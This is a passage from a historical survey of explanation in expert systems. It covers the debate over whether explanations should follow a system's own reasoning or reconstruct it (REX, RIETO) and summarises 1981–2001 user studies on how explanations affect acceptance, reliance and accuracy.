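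The developers had asked specialists in secure software to write some descriptions, to find out what good ones looked like. The specialists knew the field thoroughly, but that did not automatically mean they could write about it. Rambow observed that people usually learn to write about a new field through repeated drafts and criticism. *On the need for domain communication knowledge* (Kittredge, Korelsky and Rambow, 1991) examined two existing text planners and the genre of reports, and concluded that knowledge of how to write about a particular field was pervasive and that systems should represent it explicitly.

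In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues made a similar separation in the Security Assistant, which helped software engineers choose defences against attacks. If the program found no defence that directly prevented someone from modifying a database, it looked for what made the modification possible, such as illegal access, and recommended a defence against that.

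To reason about prevention, the program used a relation between five things: a defence, its location, the damage it prevented, the places where it prevented that damage, and any damage that would disable the defence. People usually say only that a defence prevents some damage. So a "communication engineer" designed a second, simpler model of the field, based on explanations that a human expert might give to non-experts. This model had "no role in the expert system reasoning". It also marked some relations as more important than others, much as Wallis and Shortliffe had done with concepts.

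As the expert system reasoned, extra rules filled in the second model with the facts of the case. A text planner could then produce either a short statement with links to further questions or a full paragraph for a printed document.

Barzilay and colleagues wanted people to be able to build expert systems without learning about communication. But the second model did not follow the system's reasoning, so it was poorly suited to answering "Why are you asking?", which had been the easiest question for MYCIN. Someone also had to define by hand how the two models corresponded, which weakened the fidelity that Moore and Paris had put first.

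### Cost and reuse

All this knowledge takes work to produce, and an expert system can give advice without it. Johnson and Johnson suspected that many designers saw explanation as expensive and of little added value. Barzilay and colleagues wrote that developers had been slow to adopt frameworks such as EES, possibly because representing knowledge more abstractly was a burden with no obvious connection to making the system reason. They also noted that a popular textbook stressed the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but never mentioned it in the remaining 600 pages.

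The work would be easier to justify if developers could reuse the knowledge. Moore and Paris reported reusing many of their explanation strategies in PEA, the network and intensive-care systems, and a system for diagnosing faults in a space station. These included ways to justify an action, define a term, and describe an object or the system's general method.

This is good evidence that strategies for explaining do not have to be specific to one field. But the systems all came from the same framework, and the paper doesn't report how many strategies the team had to write from scratch or how much time reuse saved. Moore and Paris also accepted, citing Kittredge and colleagues, that some fields would probably need their own strategies. Barzilay and colleagues suggested that similar systems, such as one for repairing cars and one for repairing helicopters, might share some of these strategies.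 Someone adapting a system for computer networks to heart patients could keep the strategy for defining a term, but would probably still have to find out which facts a cardiologist expects to see first.

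## Should an explanation follow the system's own reasoning? The debate of 1988 to 1994

Barzilay and colleagues took a side in an argument that was already ten years old when they gave the Security Assistant a second model just for explanations. Both sides accepted that explanations need knowledge that a program does not use to act, but they disagreed about whether an explanation could also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

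Swartout, and later Moore and Paris, thought that explanations should come from the system's own knowledge. Otherwise, a physician who reads an explanation to decide whether to trust a recommended dose may be reading about reasoning that never took place.

Wick and Thompson (1989) argued for the other side in *Reconstructive Explanation*. They complained that existing explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, and said that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. Explaining an answer then becomes a problem that a program must solve using both the trace and further knowledge of the field.

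The line of reasoning is the path a system took to its answer, and the line of explanation is the path it presents to the listener. MYCIN's explanations could skip steps but otherwise followed the program's path. Wick and Thompson let the two paths differ. They had used the two phrases as the title of a 1988 workshop paper with Paris. Three years later, Paris and Moore argued that explanations should be faithful to the system's reasoning, so the debate did not divide researchers into two fixed camps.

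Reconstruction was modelled on how people explain themselves. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, cites psychological research suggesting that experts cannot recall many details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, for example from textbooks. Wick thinks this freedom to add material may partly explain why human explanations are so good. That is possible, but people reconstruct partly because they cannot remember everything. A program can keep a complete record of its reasoning, so its designers need another reason to let explanations depart from that record.

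### How REX builds an explanation

REX was the prototype in which Wick and Thompson tried out these ideas. In Lacave and Diez's account, it works in four stages:

1. The expert system solves the problem and passes on a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects the clues that the explainer will receive, taking into account the restrictions of the problem.
3. The explainer searches a separate body of knowledge, the explanation domain, for concepts that justify those clues.
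4. Another component translates the result into ordinary language.

The explainer builds most of the explanation in the third stage, which Wick describes as reconstructing plausible connections between the elements of the line of reasoning that the explainer can observe. The explainer treats these clues as fixed and has to find a route that joins them, from the data to the conclusion. The route can include ideas that the expert system does not represent.

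Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, understood Wick and Thompson to insist that the explanation system be able to solve the original problem itself. An explainer that could only rephrase the expert system's steps would not help when those steps were what kept the user from understanding. But meeting this requirement means building something close to a second expert system.

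REX also lets developers decide how closely an explanation follows the trace. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, call this the degree of coupling and say that adjusting it lets REX serve different audiences. For example, suppose the houseplant program has advised the owner to stop watering, and a filter like REX's controls how much of the program's reasoning reaches the explainer.

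| Coupling and audience | Clues that reach the explainer | A possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tight, for a programmer | Yellow leaves, wet soil, roots short of air, stop watering | Rule 1 established the shortage of air, and Rule 2 then produced the advice |
| Looser, for an apprentice gardener | Wet soil, roots short of air, stop watering | Water has filled the gaps in the soil that normally hold air, and a dry week will let the air back in |
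| Loosest, for the owner | Wet soil, stop watering | Soil that stays wet encourages root rot, so let it dry out |

The second explanation adds a mechanism to the program's reasoning. The third is decent gardening advice, but it replaces that reasoning with one about rot, for which the program has no rule.

### A reconstruction worked through

Kühn and Birk, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, took reconstruction further than REX with RIETO, a tool that does not use the trace at all. RIETO explains production plans for a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal while a cutting tool shapes it. A plan lists the cuts in order, with the tool, speed and feed (how far the tool advances per rotation) for each one.

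They took their definition of an explanation from the philosophy of science. Let E be the fact that the user asks about, such as the speed of a cut. An explanation X consists of a set T of general statements and a set A of facts about the case:

X = T ∪ A, where X ⇒ E

In words, the general statements and the facts together must logically imply E. X must also contain nothing unnecessary, and it cannot contain E itself, which would make the explanation trivial. The definition does not mention the program that produced the plan, so any rule that implies the right answer is acceptable, whether or not the planner applied it.

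Usually several rules would do, so RIETO needs a way to choose. When a user asks why an item in the plan has a particular value, it applies four criteria:

1. The rule must be about that item. RIETO collects every rule that draws a conclusion about cutting speed, for example, including rules that recommend a different speed.
2. The rule must apply to this job. RIETO checks this by trying to prove the rule's conditions from the description of the job.
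3. The rule must agree with the whole plan. A rule that gets the speed right but recommends a different feed would be misleading.
4. If several rules remain, the one that fits the case most specifically wins.

One recommendation in the knowledge base is to make rough cuts in cast iron at a speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8 millimetres per rotation. Suppose a plan sets a speed of 500 and a feed of 0.45 for such a cut, and a machinist asks why the speed is 500. The left column below sketches what a trace would contain, based on the planner's general method. The right column follows RIETO's procedure.

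| Line of reasoning (the planner) | Line of explanation (RIETO) |
|---|---|
| Classify the material, which the job description gives as GGG80, as cast iron | Rough cuts in cast iron should have a speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8 |
| Match the features of the job with a skeletal plan, which is an outline of the cuts | This is a rough cut, and the workpiece is cast iron |
| Refine the outline step by step until every cut has a tool, a speed and a feed | If the machinist asks why the recommendation is right: otherwise the tool wears out quickly |

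The right column is more useful to the machinist, who can look for tool wear. But that column explains only why a speed below 800 is sensible. The recommendation doesn't imply 500, and a plan with a speed of 600 would have received the same explanation. If the planner had a reason for choosing 500, that reason is in the left column.

The user can then question the rule itself. In Kühn and Birk's sample session, a user asks why a cutting insert has size 15. RIETO answers that cuts with a medium chip section should use a square insert of that size. The user asks why this rule is valid, then where it comes from, and RIETO cites a basic textbook on lathing.

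RIETO gets such reasons and references from notes that its builders collected along with the rules. The builders asked an expert to explain existing production plans using textbook passages and his own experience, and they stored his explanations. The note on tool wear is therefore explanation-only information by the deletion test. Like the paragraph about burns in GUIDON, it is plain text, so RIETO can display it but cannot check it.

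### How much a trace can explain by itself

Wick and Slagle had also built a system called Joe to find out how much an ordinary expert system could explain without extra knowledge. They compared a good explanation to the first paragraph of a news story, which covers who, what, where, when, why and how. According to Southwick, Joe could answer "who" because it recorded the author of each data entry, and "when" because it time-stamped each value. Wick and Slagle also wanted users to be able to change the time a question referred to. Fennel and Johannes report that a user could ask "Why would you ever ask me for this information?" as well as "Why do you want to know this now?"

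Expert systems had plenty of room for such additions. Southwick describes work that applied a classification of 13 kinds of question to these systems and found that HOW and WHY covered at most three of them.

Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* describes a similar approach in JEMAH, a machine translation system. JEMAH translates a sentence by applying grammar rules that transform a tree representing the sentence's structure. After applying each rule, it stores the rule's name, the new tree, and the parts that the rule deleted, created or changed. The explanation facility works backwards through this history.

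One of the sample sentences is "This information is the input to activate the inventory control application." When the user asks about the word "activate", JEMAH lists the six grammar rules that affected its translation into the Malay word *menggerakkan*. One of them built an infinitive clause from "to" and the verb. JEMAH also gives an alternative translation, *menghidupkan giat*, but does not explain why it chose the first, which is probably what a translator checking the output would most like to know.

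The history did let users ask one valuable kind of question: what would have happened if a value had been different? JEMAH would return to that point, change the value and rerun the translation. The answer was reliable because it came from the program's actual behaviour. An explainer with information about Malay grammar but not about JEMAH could not reliably predict the result.

JEMAH could not answer questions about its strategy, because the order in which it applied rules was implicit in the engine. Tong also treated each dictionary stage as a single step, so the facility could not show what happened inside it. The claim to use no supplementary knowledge needs some qualification, because JEMAH had files of prepared text describing each rule at two levels of detail. It needed them because rule names such as VCL-PCLCIRC mean nothing to most people. Joe's time stamps and authors' names were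 also additions, although a computer can record those automatically. Tong planned to add more knowledge in later versions to improve the quality and range of the explanations.

### What the user is asking about

B. Chandrasekaran's group at Ohio State University tried to sort out what a system might have to explain. Three of their categories had appeared in a 1989 article by Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson. Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, illustrates them with made-up questions to a medical program. (Cholestasis is a blockage in the flow of bile, and portal hypertension is high pressure in the veins that lead to the liver.)

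| Kind of explanation | Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-based | Why do you say the patient has cholestasis? | The findings in this case: high bilirubin, jaundice, and X-rays suggesting an obstruction |
| Knowledge justification | Why does high bilirubin indicate cholestasis? | The origin of the rule |
| Strategic | Why didn't you consider portal hypertension? | The program's strategy: it had ruled out circulatory diseases, so it skipped special cases of them |

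Someone may have taken a rule from a textbook, generalised it from past cases, inferred it as the best explanation of certain symptoms, or derived it from a deeper understanding of the field. Developers can record the rule's origin when they build the knowledge base, but they cannot prepare the other two kinds of answer in advance because there are too many possible cases.

Chandrasekaran adds two more kinds. One relates the system's actions to the type of task, such as diagnosis, since users of a diagnostic program want to know that its conclusions meet the goals of a diagnosis. The other gives a plausible causal story for a conclusion.

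Chandrasekaran also names the two sides of the dispute "introspecting" and "concocting". A system introspects when it explains a decision by examining its own records and knowledge. It concocts when it finds a justification that does not depend on how it made the decision. He thinks concocting is sometimes necessary, because a system may have no record of its reasoning or an incomprehensible one. He compares a concocted explanation to a mathematical proof, which shows that a theorem is true without necessarily showing how the mathematician discovered it.

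Chandrasekaran's group concentrated on introspection, but its causal stories are not clearly introspective. A user may want a causal story whether or not the program did any causal reasoning, and the system has to generate it when the user asks, so by Chandrasekaran's own definition it is at least partly concocted.

This seems right, because the kinds of explanation describe different things. The answer about cholestasis describes what the program did, so it is false if the program never used the X-rays, however strongly they support the diagnosis. The answer about bilirubin describes the human body. A user can check it in a textbook, and it remains true even if the author wrote the rule for a different reason.

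### When a plausible account is false

The explanation about root rot in the plant example justifies the advice reasonably well, but it is false as a report of what the program did. If the owner pulls up the plant and finds no rot, she may conclude that the program was wrong and keep watering. The program's actual reason, the lack of air, may still hold, but she was never told about it.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. If Rule 1 is faulty, an explainer that knows a lot about plants may still find a reasonable argument for the advice. The owner will then trust the program more than she should, including next time, when there may be no reasonable argument for what it advises. Southwick warned that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they need to refute it. He wanted to judge explanations by whether they enable users to act on a conclusion or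 reject it.

Kühn and Birk put the objection to themselves bluntly, asking whether a reconstructive explanation deceives the user. They conceded the point for developers, who have to verify that the program uses its knowledge correctly and therefore need the trace. For end users they gave a different answer, which involves three solutions to the same problem:

- S<sub>O</sub> is the best solution in practice.
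- S<sub>P</sub> is the solution that the problem solver proposes.
- S<sub>E</sub> is the solution that the explanation tool can support with the most convincing arguments.

Ideally all three are the same. Kühn and Birk say that when they differ, the user is misled if either S<sub>E</sub> or S<sub>P</sub> is far from S<sub>O</sub>. The distance between S<sub>P</sub> and S<sub>E</sub> matters less. A machinist wants a plan that works, so a tool that criticises a bad plan helps more than one that faithfully reports how the planner arrived at it.

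They also expected S<sub>E</sub> to be better than S<sub>P</sub>, because the planner has to ignore some relevant knowledge to finish a plan, while the explanation tool examines one item at a time and can consider everything relevant to it. They called this a reasonable assumption but did not test it. S<sub>P</sub> could easily be better instead, because the best speed for a cut may depend on choices elsewhere in the plan. And since both programs use the same knowledge base, a wrong rule could cause errors in both.

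RIETO's ability to criticise a plan also depends on what the user asks. In response to "Why?", it searches for rules that support the plan, and reports rules against it only if it finds none in favour. A user who wants to see both has to choose "Info?", which lists every applicable rule, or "Why not?" with an alternative value. For "Why not?", RIETO sorts the arguments into those for the plan, those for the alternative and those that support both. If all the arguments favour the alternative, it reports that the alternative is better. This is an advantage over a trace, which contains only what the planner considered. But a user who trusts the plan will probably ask only "Why?", and Kühn and Birk themselves describe the answer to that question as biased in the plan's favour.

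The question "Why not?" is also ambiguous. RIETO can explain what is wrong with a speed of 800, but it cannot explain why the planner didn't choose 800, because it has no access to the planner's decisions. Someone who wants to improve the planner needs the second explanation.

Fennel and Johannes looked for a compromise. They did not require the explanation system to solve the problem itself, and they accepted that it might present an artificial tree of reasoning. But they thought the tree should convey at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and the way the system had searched it. They also suggested writing rules in the form "if, then, because", so that developers would start recording reasons in their first interviews with experts. They gave short tutorials on basic concepts as an example of material that belongs in the explanation system rather than the problem solver. The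 compromise is sensible, though "feeling" leaves it unclear how far the tree may differ from what the system did.

A stricter rule would require the system to tell users whether an explanation is a reconstruction or a record of its reasoning. If a program did not consider root rot when giving its advice, it could still honestly say, "Wet soil encourages root rot, which is another reason to stop watering." But "I advised you to stop watering because of root rot" would be a false claim about the program, even though the facts about plants are the same. This distinction resolves much of the dispute. Reconstruction is a good way to justify a conclusion, but only a record can show how the system reached it. The same issue returned with the written reasoning of language models.

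The disagreement doesn't go away completely, because users cannot always separate the merits of a piece of advice from the reliability of its source. A person who asks "why?" usually wants to decide whether to follow the advice, and both matter to that decision.

### The 1993 workshop

By 1993 opinion had moved towards Wick and Thompson, at least among researchers at a workshop on explanation and problem solving at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Wick recalls that participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 had argued heatedly about whether explanation was a task in its own right. In 1993 most participants agreed that it was, and that it ranked equally with solving the problem. Wick was an interested party and presents his article as his own perspective.

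The participants had set out to examine how explanations depend on the type of problem, the way the system represents the object it reasons about, and its problem-solving method. They decided that this list lacked the user and the context, which interact with all three. They also concluded that, in trace-based explanations, the method is useful mainly for comparisons, such as what-if and why-not questions. For some classes of user, reconstruction could answer those questions without access to the method.

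Another conclusion was that six models are enough to support explanation: models of the artifact, the solution, the process, the domain, the control and the user. Wick does not define them individually. Presumably, for the lathe, the artifact is the workpiece, the solution is the plan, and the domain model covers metals and cutting. The process and control models would then describe how the planner works and how it chooses its next step. Each model has to support several viewpoints so that the system can adapt explanations to particular users. The list is a useful summary of twenty years of work, and most of its entries correspond to something that MYCIN lacked or kept implicit. The claim that six are enough came out of a discussion, and Wick's article includes no test of it.

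The most ambitious idea was that explanations could influence the reasoning. Wick distinguishes three arrangements. In the traditional one, the system solves the problem and then explains the answer. In the second, the system uses explanations while it works, but they do not change its overall strategy. For example, it might become more confident in a hypothesis it could also have reached by other methods. In the third, an explanation can lead the system to abandon its strategy, much as someone describing a problem to a colleague may notice what they had missed.

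Wick gives the example of a system that has learned some of its rules from experience. If a separate explainer cannot justify one of these rules from other knowledge, it may have found an exception that the learning process missed. The explainer's knowledge would then be used for more than explanation, and mistakes in it would be easier to notice.

Wick saw a more immediate benefit for explanations to end users. If an expert system's method is too complicated for the user to follow, the explainer could substitute a simpler method that leads to the same answer. Engineers designing the problem solver would then have less need to consider whether users could understand it. Davis had accepted limits on how MYCIN could reason so that its steps would make sense to physicians. Reconstruction removes the need for such limits, but someone still has to decide what users need to know and put it into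 the explainer. This arrangement is also the most likely to misinform users about the system, because the simpler method may give the same answer as the real one in this case but a different answer in the next.

Wick expected many results in the next few years. When Lacave and Diez reviewed the field ten years later, they found isolated pieces of work that people seldom used in real applications. They wrote that most expert systems of the time gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had.

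## What users did with explanations: studies from 1981 to 2001

Most developers left out the extra knowledge that researchers wanted systems to include, and it was not clear that users were worse off without it. Dhaliwal pointed out in a 1993 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, that people had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN. ("Knowledge-based system" is a broader term for an expert system.) According to Dhaliwal, nobody had shown that users consulted explanations, or that those who did benefited from them. There was, however, some evidence about what users wanted.

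### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing in August 1980. The other 61 worked at Stanford's medical school or in affiliated practices. One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of such a program, and respondents rated their agreement with each on a scale from -2 to +2.

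| Demand | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | -0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

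The physicians rated explanation highest of the 15 demands, and they disagreed less about it than about any other. Experience with computers made no difference to their demands. The ratings are also relevant to the dispute about reconstruction, because the physicians cared much more that a program explain its decisions than that it think as they do.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if it was impressively accurate. The ratings don't support so strong a conclusion, because the physicians rated each demand separately and never had to give up accuracy or their own time to get an explanation. Nearly half of them had no experience with computers. They were endorsing the general idea of explanation, and it is hard to see why anyone would oppose that.

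The statement the physicians endorsed also doesn't specify what an explanation should contain. Both a list of the rules MYCIN had applied and an account of how steroids weaken the immune system would satisfy it. The survey therefore cannot show whether physicians wanted the information MYCIN lacked.

The physicians surveyed may also have been unrepresentative. Only 41% of those outside the course returned the questionnaire, and nearly everyone in the survey was an academic, worked with academics or had chosen to attend the course. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country. On the next page they write that there is no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently, which is too optimistic given the footnote.

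### Four outcomes

Explanations may have been in such demand because people wanted them for several different reasons. Suppose the houseplant program tells an owner to stop watering and explains why. A researcher could look for at least four effects of the explanation.

| Outcome | What the researcher has to find out |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Are owners more willing to stop watering when they get the explanation? |
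| Correct reliance | Do they stop when the advice is right, and keep watering when it is wrong? |
| Learning | Can they diagnose the next plant without the program? |
| Debugging | Can a programmer find the faulty rule, and how long does it take? |

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. The old story about bacteria eating glucose was false, but it helped medical students remember a rule. A persuasive argument for bad advice makes users more likely to accept it, so they rely on the system when they should not.

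Researchers who built explanation facilities did not always distinguish between helping users understand advice and persuading them to accept it. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Both qualities help when the advice is right, but when it is wrong, the physician needs to understand it without being persuaded.

### Justification and acceptance

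*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports the clearest experiment on acceptance. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that performed diagnostic auditing tasks and offered three types of explanation: trace, justification and strategy. Ye and Johnson measured how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions.

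Southwick illustrates three similar types with a program that blames a clogged fuel filter for a dead engine:

- Trace: the driver reported that the engine spluttered, and a spluttering engine may mean a faulty filter.
- Strategy: there are three engine systems to check, and the program began with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there.
- Justification, which Southwick calls a deep explanation: a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

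Ye and Johnson found that explanations can make a system's advice more acceptable, and that justification changed the experienced auditors' attitudes the most, more than a report of the system's steps did. Justification is what MYCIN's rules left out and what XPLAIN was built to record, so this finding is the best support so far for the claim that the missing information matters to users.

Gregor and Benbasat had predicted in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review, that explanations with adequate justification should be more persuasive and lead to more trust, agreement and satisfaction. They relied on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim is based on data, a warrant connects the two, and backing supports the warrant if someone challenges it. For the plant program, the claim is that the owner should stop watering, and the data are yellow leaves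 and wet soil. Rules 1 and 2 are the warrants, and the note on water, air and nitrogen is the backing for Rule 1. A trace contains everything except the backing, so it gives an owner who doubts the rule no reason to accept it.

A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, found an even broader effect when it compared systems with and without justifications. Most of the users' ratings depended strongly on whether the system had justifications, even ratings of how easy it was to use, which justifications don't change. The dissertation treats this as a sign that acceptance may depend on justification. It's also a reason to be careful with ratings. If people who like a system's justifications also find its keyboard commands easier, a favourable rating of one feature may be poor evidence about that feature.

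Ye and Johnson compared three types of explanation with only twenty auditors, and auditing is a special kind of work. They expected their findings to hold in similar fields, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Medicine fits that description fairly well. But an increase in acceptance is also hardest to interpret in these fields, because users often have no independent way to find out that the advice was wrong.

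The result supports showing justifications to users, but it does not favour Swartout's way of producing them over Wick and Thompson's, because the system was simulated. An auditor responds to what a justification contains, and cannot see whether a program derived it from its knowledge or a researcher wrote it.

### When more acceptance is worse

How often users accept advice can differ from how often they rely on it correctly. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a program gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. A correct response is to accept right advice or reject wrong advice, so a user who accepts all 100 pieces responds correctly to only 80.

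| Explanation | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Makes all advice more convincing | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Helps users tell right from wrong | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

Measured only by acceptance, the explanation that makes everything more convincing would score higher, 90 to 76. But users who get it accept more wrong advice than users who get no explanation.

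The same explanation also increases the number of correct responses, from 62 to 74, although it teaches users nothing about which advice to trust. This happens because the program is usually right. If an explanation raises the acceptance rate by *d* for right and wrong advice alike, and a share *p* of the advice is right, then the share of correct responses changes by

*dp* − *d*(1 − *p*) = *d*(2*p* − 1)

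Here *d* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.8, so the change is 0.12, or 12 responses in 100. The change is negative whenever the program is wrong more than half the time.

It can also do harm when the program is usually right, because mistakes differ in cost. Let *b* be the benefit of accepting a piece of right advice and *h* the harm of accepting a piece of wrong advice. Then greater acceptance does more harm than good if

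*h*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

If a program is right 80% of the time, users would have been better off without the explanation if following a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as following a right one does good. A wrong dose of digitalis could easily do that much harm.

*p* is an average. Swartout had warned that rules of thumb fail in unusual cases, so even a very good program may be wrong about most of the patients its rules don't fit. A persuasive explanation is most dangerous for those patients, but it is also most useful for them if the physician can see that the stated reason doesn't apply.

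On average, the physicians whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed thought it somewhat unlikely that computer advice would lead to "cookbook medicine" and diminish judgement, though they disagreed a good deal. They also did not expect a program to be infallible, and someone who accepts that a program will make mistakes needs a way to recognise them.

### Who consults explanations, and whether it helps

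Dhaliwal's experiment measured decisions as well as opinions. Eighty people, both experts and novices, used a financial analysis system to make judgements under uncertainty. They could choose among Why, How and Strategic explanations. Some explanations were feedforward, available before users saw the system's conclusions, and others were feedback, available afterwards.

Users consulted feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones, and Why and How explanations significantly more than Strategic ones. Experts and novices used about the same proportion of the available explanations but preferred different types.

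The effects on users split in an unexpected way:

| Greater use of | Accuracy of judgements | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback explanations | Improved | No effect |
| Feedforward explanations | No effect | Higher |

So different explanations went with better judgements and with higher ratings. If Dhaliwal had only asked people how useful the system was, feedforward explanations would have looked more successful. This result is the strongest reason in any of these studies not to treat users' opinions as evidence about their decisions.

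Among the feedback explanations, use of the Why type improved accuracy. This result points in the same direction as Ye and Johnson's, but the two don't measure the same thing, because researchers used labels such as Why and How in different ways. MYCIN's WHY reported only a rule and a goal, while in a later experiment by Mao, How explanations could be "deep" ones.

Dhaliwal also found that people consulted more explanations when they agreed moderately with the system than when they agreed very strongly or hardly at all.

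Both ends of this curve are a problem for correct reliance. A user who agrees with wrong advice has the most need to look at the reasons for it, but is among the least likely to do so. A user who strongly disagrees with correct advice will miss the argument that might have changed their mind. Gregor and Benbasat list a perceived anomaly as one of the main occasions when explanations matter to users, and strong disagreement seems to be a large anomaly, so we might expect these users to look. Perhaps people look for an explanation when advice puzzles them, but stop once they have decided that the system is no good.

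In 1996, *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* set out a framework for studying four things: how people use explanations, what they learn from them, and how explanations affect their perceptions and their decisions. The framework is mostly about people who receive advice, so it has no separate category for debugging. It separates perceptions from decisions, as Dhaliwal's results suggest a framework should.

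*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) describes an experiment in which 41 people used a working program for personal financial planning rather than one built for the laboratory. They first worked through a guided stage. Some of the later problems required them to cooperate with the program by contributing procedures, constraints or strategies as well as facts.

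People consulted more explanations when they had to cooperate, especially if they had explored the explanations thoroughly during the guided stage. Those who consulted more also solved problems better, and there was some evidence that this relationship was stronger for cooperative problems. This makes sense because an owner needs to know why Rule 1 is right to suggest a different treatment, but not to answer the plant program's questions.

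In both experiments, though, users decided how many explanations to open. Careful people might open more explanations and also make better decisions for other reasons. They would presumably read both feedback and feedforward explanations, but Dhaliwal found an improvement only with feedback. This is evidence against that alternative, but does not rule it out.

A gain in accuracy is also ambiguous, as the calculation above shows. If a system's advice is mostly good, users become more accurate simply by following it more often. To tell whether their judgement has improved, a researcher has to include cases in which the advice is wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

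### The effort of looking

Mao's 1995 thesis, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, examined whether it matters how easily users can get at an explanation. In the experiment, 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem. Each used one of two systems that contained the same information. One presented its explanations as ordinary text, and the other used hypertext, so users could follow a link from a term in the system's output to the knowledge behind it.

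Mao, Benbasat and Dhaliwal's *Enhancing explanations in knowledge-based systems with hypertext* (1996) describes a separate base of deep knowledge that supplements a system's conclusions. This is a fairly direct example of information used only for explanation.

With hypertext, both experts and novices requested significantly more deep explanations, and their decisions became significantly more accurate. People in that group requested about 37% of their deep explanations while forming a judgement, rather than while reading about a concept in the abstract. Mao also had participants think aloud. Their comments showed that recommendations could be hard to understand without the relevant knowledge or a way to reach it, and that deep explanations helped most with unfamiliar concepts.

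This experiment shows that a developer can record all the extra knowledge and still lose much of the benefit by putting it somewhere inconvenient. It does not compare having justifications with not having them, because both groups had the same information.

The dissertation on variations in explanation compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request. Its results indicated that even a single keystroke may affect whether people look at an explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe had blamed a similar inconvenience for the neglect of MYCIN's summaries.

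People who are busy with a task may also put off learning things that would help them do it. The 2001 study of financial planning calls this the production paradox, which researchers had first observed with on-line help. Gregor and Benbasat therefore advise that systems present explanations automatically if they can do so unobtrusively, or else through hypertext links, and that the explanations be specific to the case in hand.

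Mao found that experts asked for a much higher share of How explanations than novices did, and for fewer Why and Strategic explanations. This fits the history of MYCIN, because physicians who used it could supply many of the justifications themselves, whereas GUIDON's students could not. But Ye and Johnson's auditors were also experienced professionals, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. The explanations people request apparently don't reliably predict which ones will influence them, at least across different tasks and different definitions of the explanation types.

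Gregor and Benbasat complained that the designers of newer systems, and of help functions in programs such as word processors, often neglected earlier research findings. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) complains similarly, 26 years later, that studies of explanation now concentrate on AI and overlook older practices, such as search engine explanations or reminders about phishing. It also notes that the field still lacked a comprehensive synthesis of studies of how users perceive and respond to explanations, and sets out to provide one.

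### Learning and debugging

Gregor and Benbasat report that suitably designed explanations have improved learning as well as performance. A person who makes better decisions while reading explanations may have learned something or may only be following the text. The straightforward way to find out is to take the system away. If a plant owner who used the program can then work out why another plant has yellow leaves, she has learned something from it.

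People who perform better with a system could even learn less, if they stop working things out for themselves. Physicians seem to have been divided about whether a program should significantly reduce how much technical knowledge they have to learn and remember. Their ratings of this demand averaged -0.08 and varied widely in both directions.

Most of the evidence that explanations help with debugging comes from experience, not experiments. Lacave and Diez call explanations of a system's reasoning invaluable for finding and correcting inaccurate knowledge during evaluation, and Davis's demonstration with MYCIN shows how that can work. But the studies by Ye and Johnson, Dhaliwal, and Mao asked participants to judge financial and auditing problems rather than debug a system. Researchers could test debugging by planting errors in a knowledge base and giving one group of programmers a trace, another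 the recorded reasons, and a third both.

There is no reason to expect justification to do best in that comparison just because it did with the auditors. A programmer who wants to know which rule fired needs the trace. If the rule fired as intended but is medically wrong, as with myxedema in the old Digitalis Advisor, the trace will only confirm that the program ran as written, and the programmer will need the reason behind the rule to see the mistake.

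## Simulated characters that explain their actions, 1994 to 2026

The auditors and accountants in those experiments asked about a program's conclusions. From the 1990s, researchers also had to explain actions, because training programs began to include simulated characters. Suppose a trainee is commanding a virtual fire crew and one of the firefighters doesn't follow an order. The trainee can't tell from the screen whether the firefighter misunderstood the order or refused it because it was dangerous. The trainee needs to speak more clearly in the first case and give safer orders in the second.

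A human playing the firefighter could explain the character's actions. But Harbers and colleagues point out that many of these roles need specialists, who are often unavailable, so it would help if the software that plays a role could also explain the character's actions.

### Finding reasons by experiment

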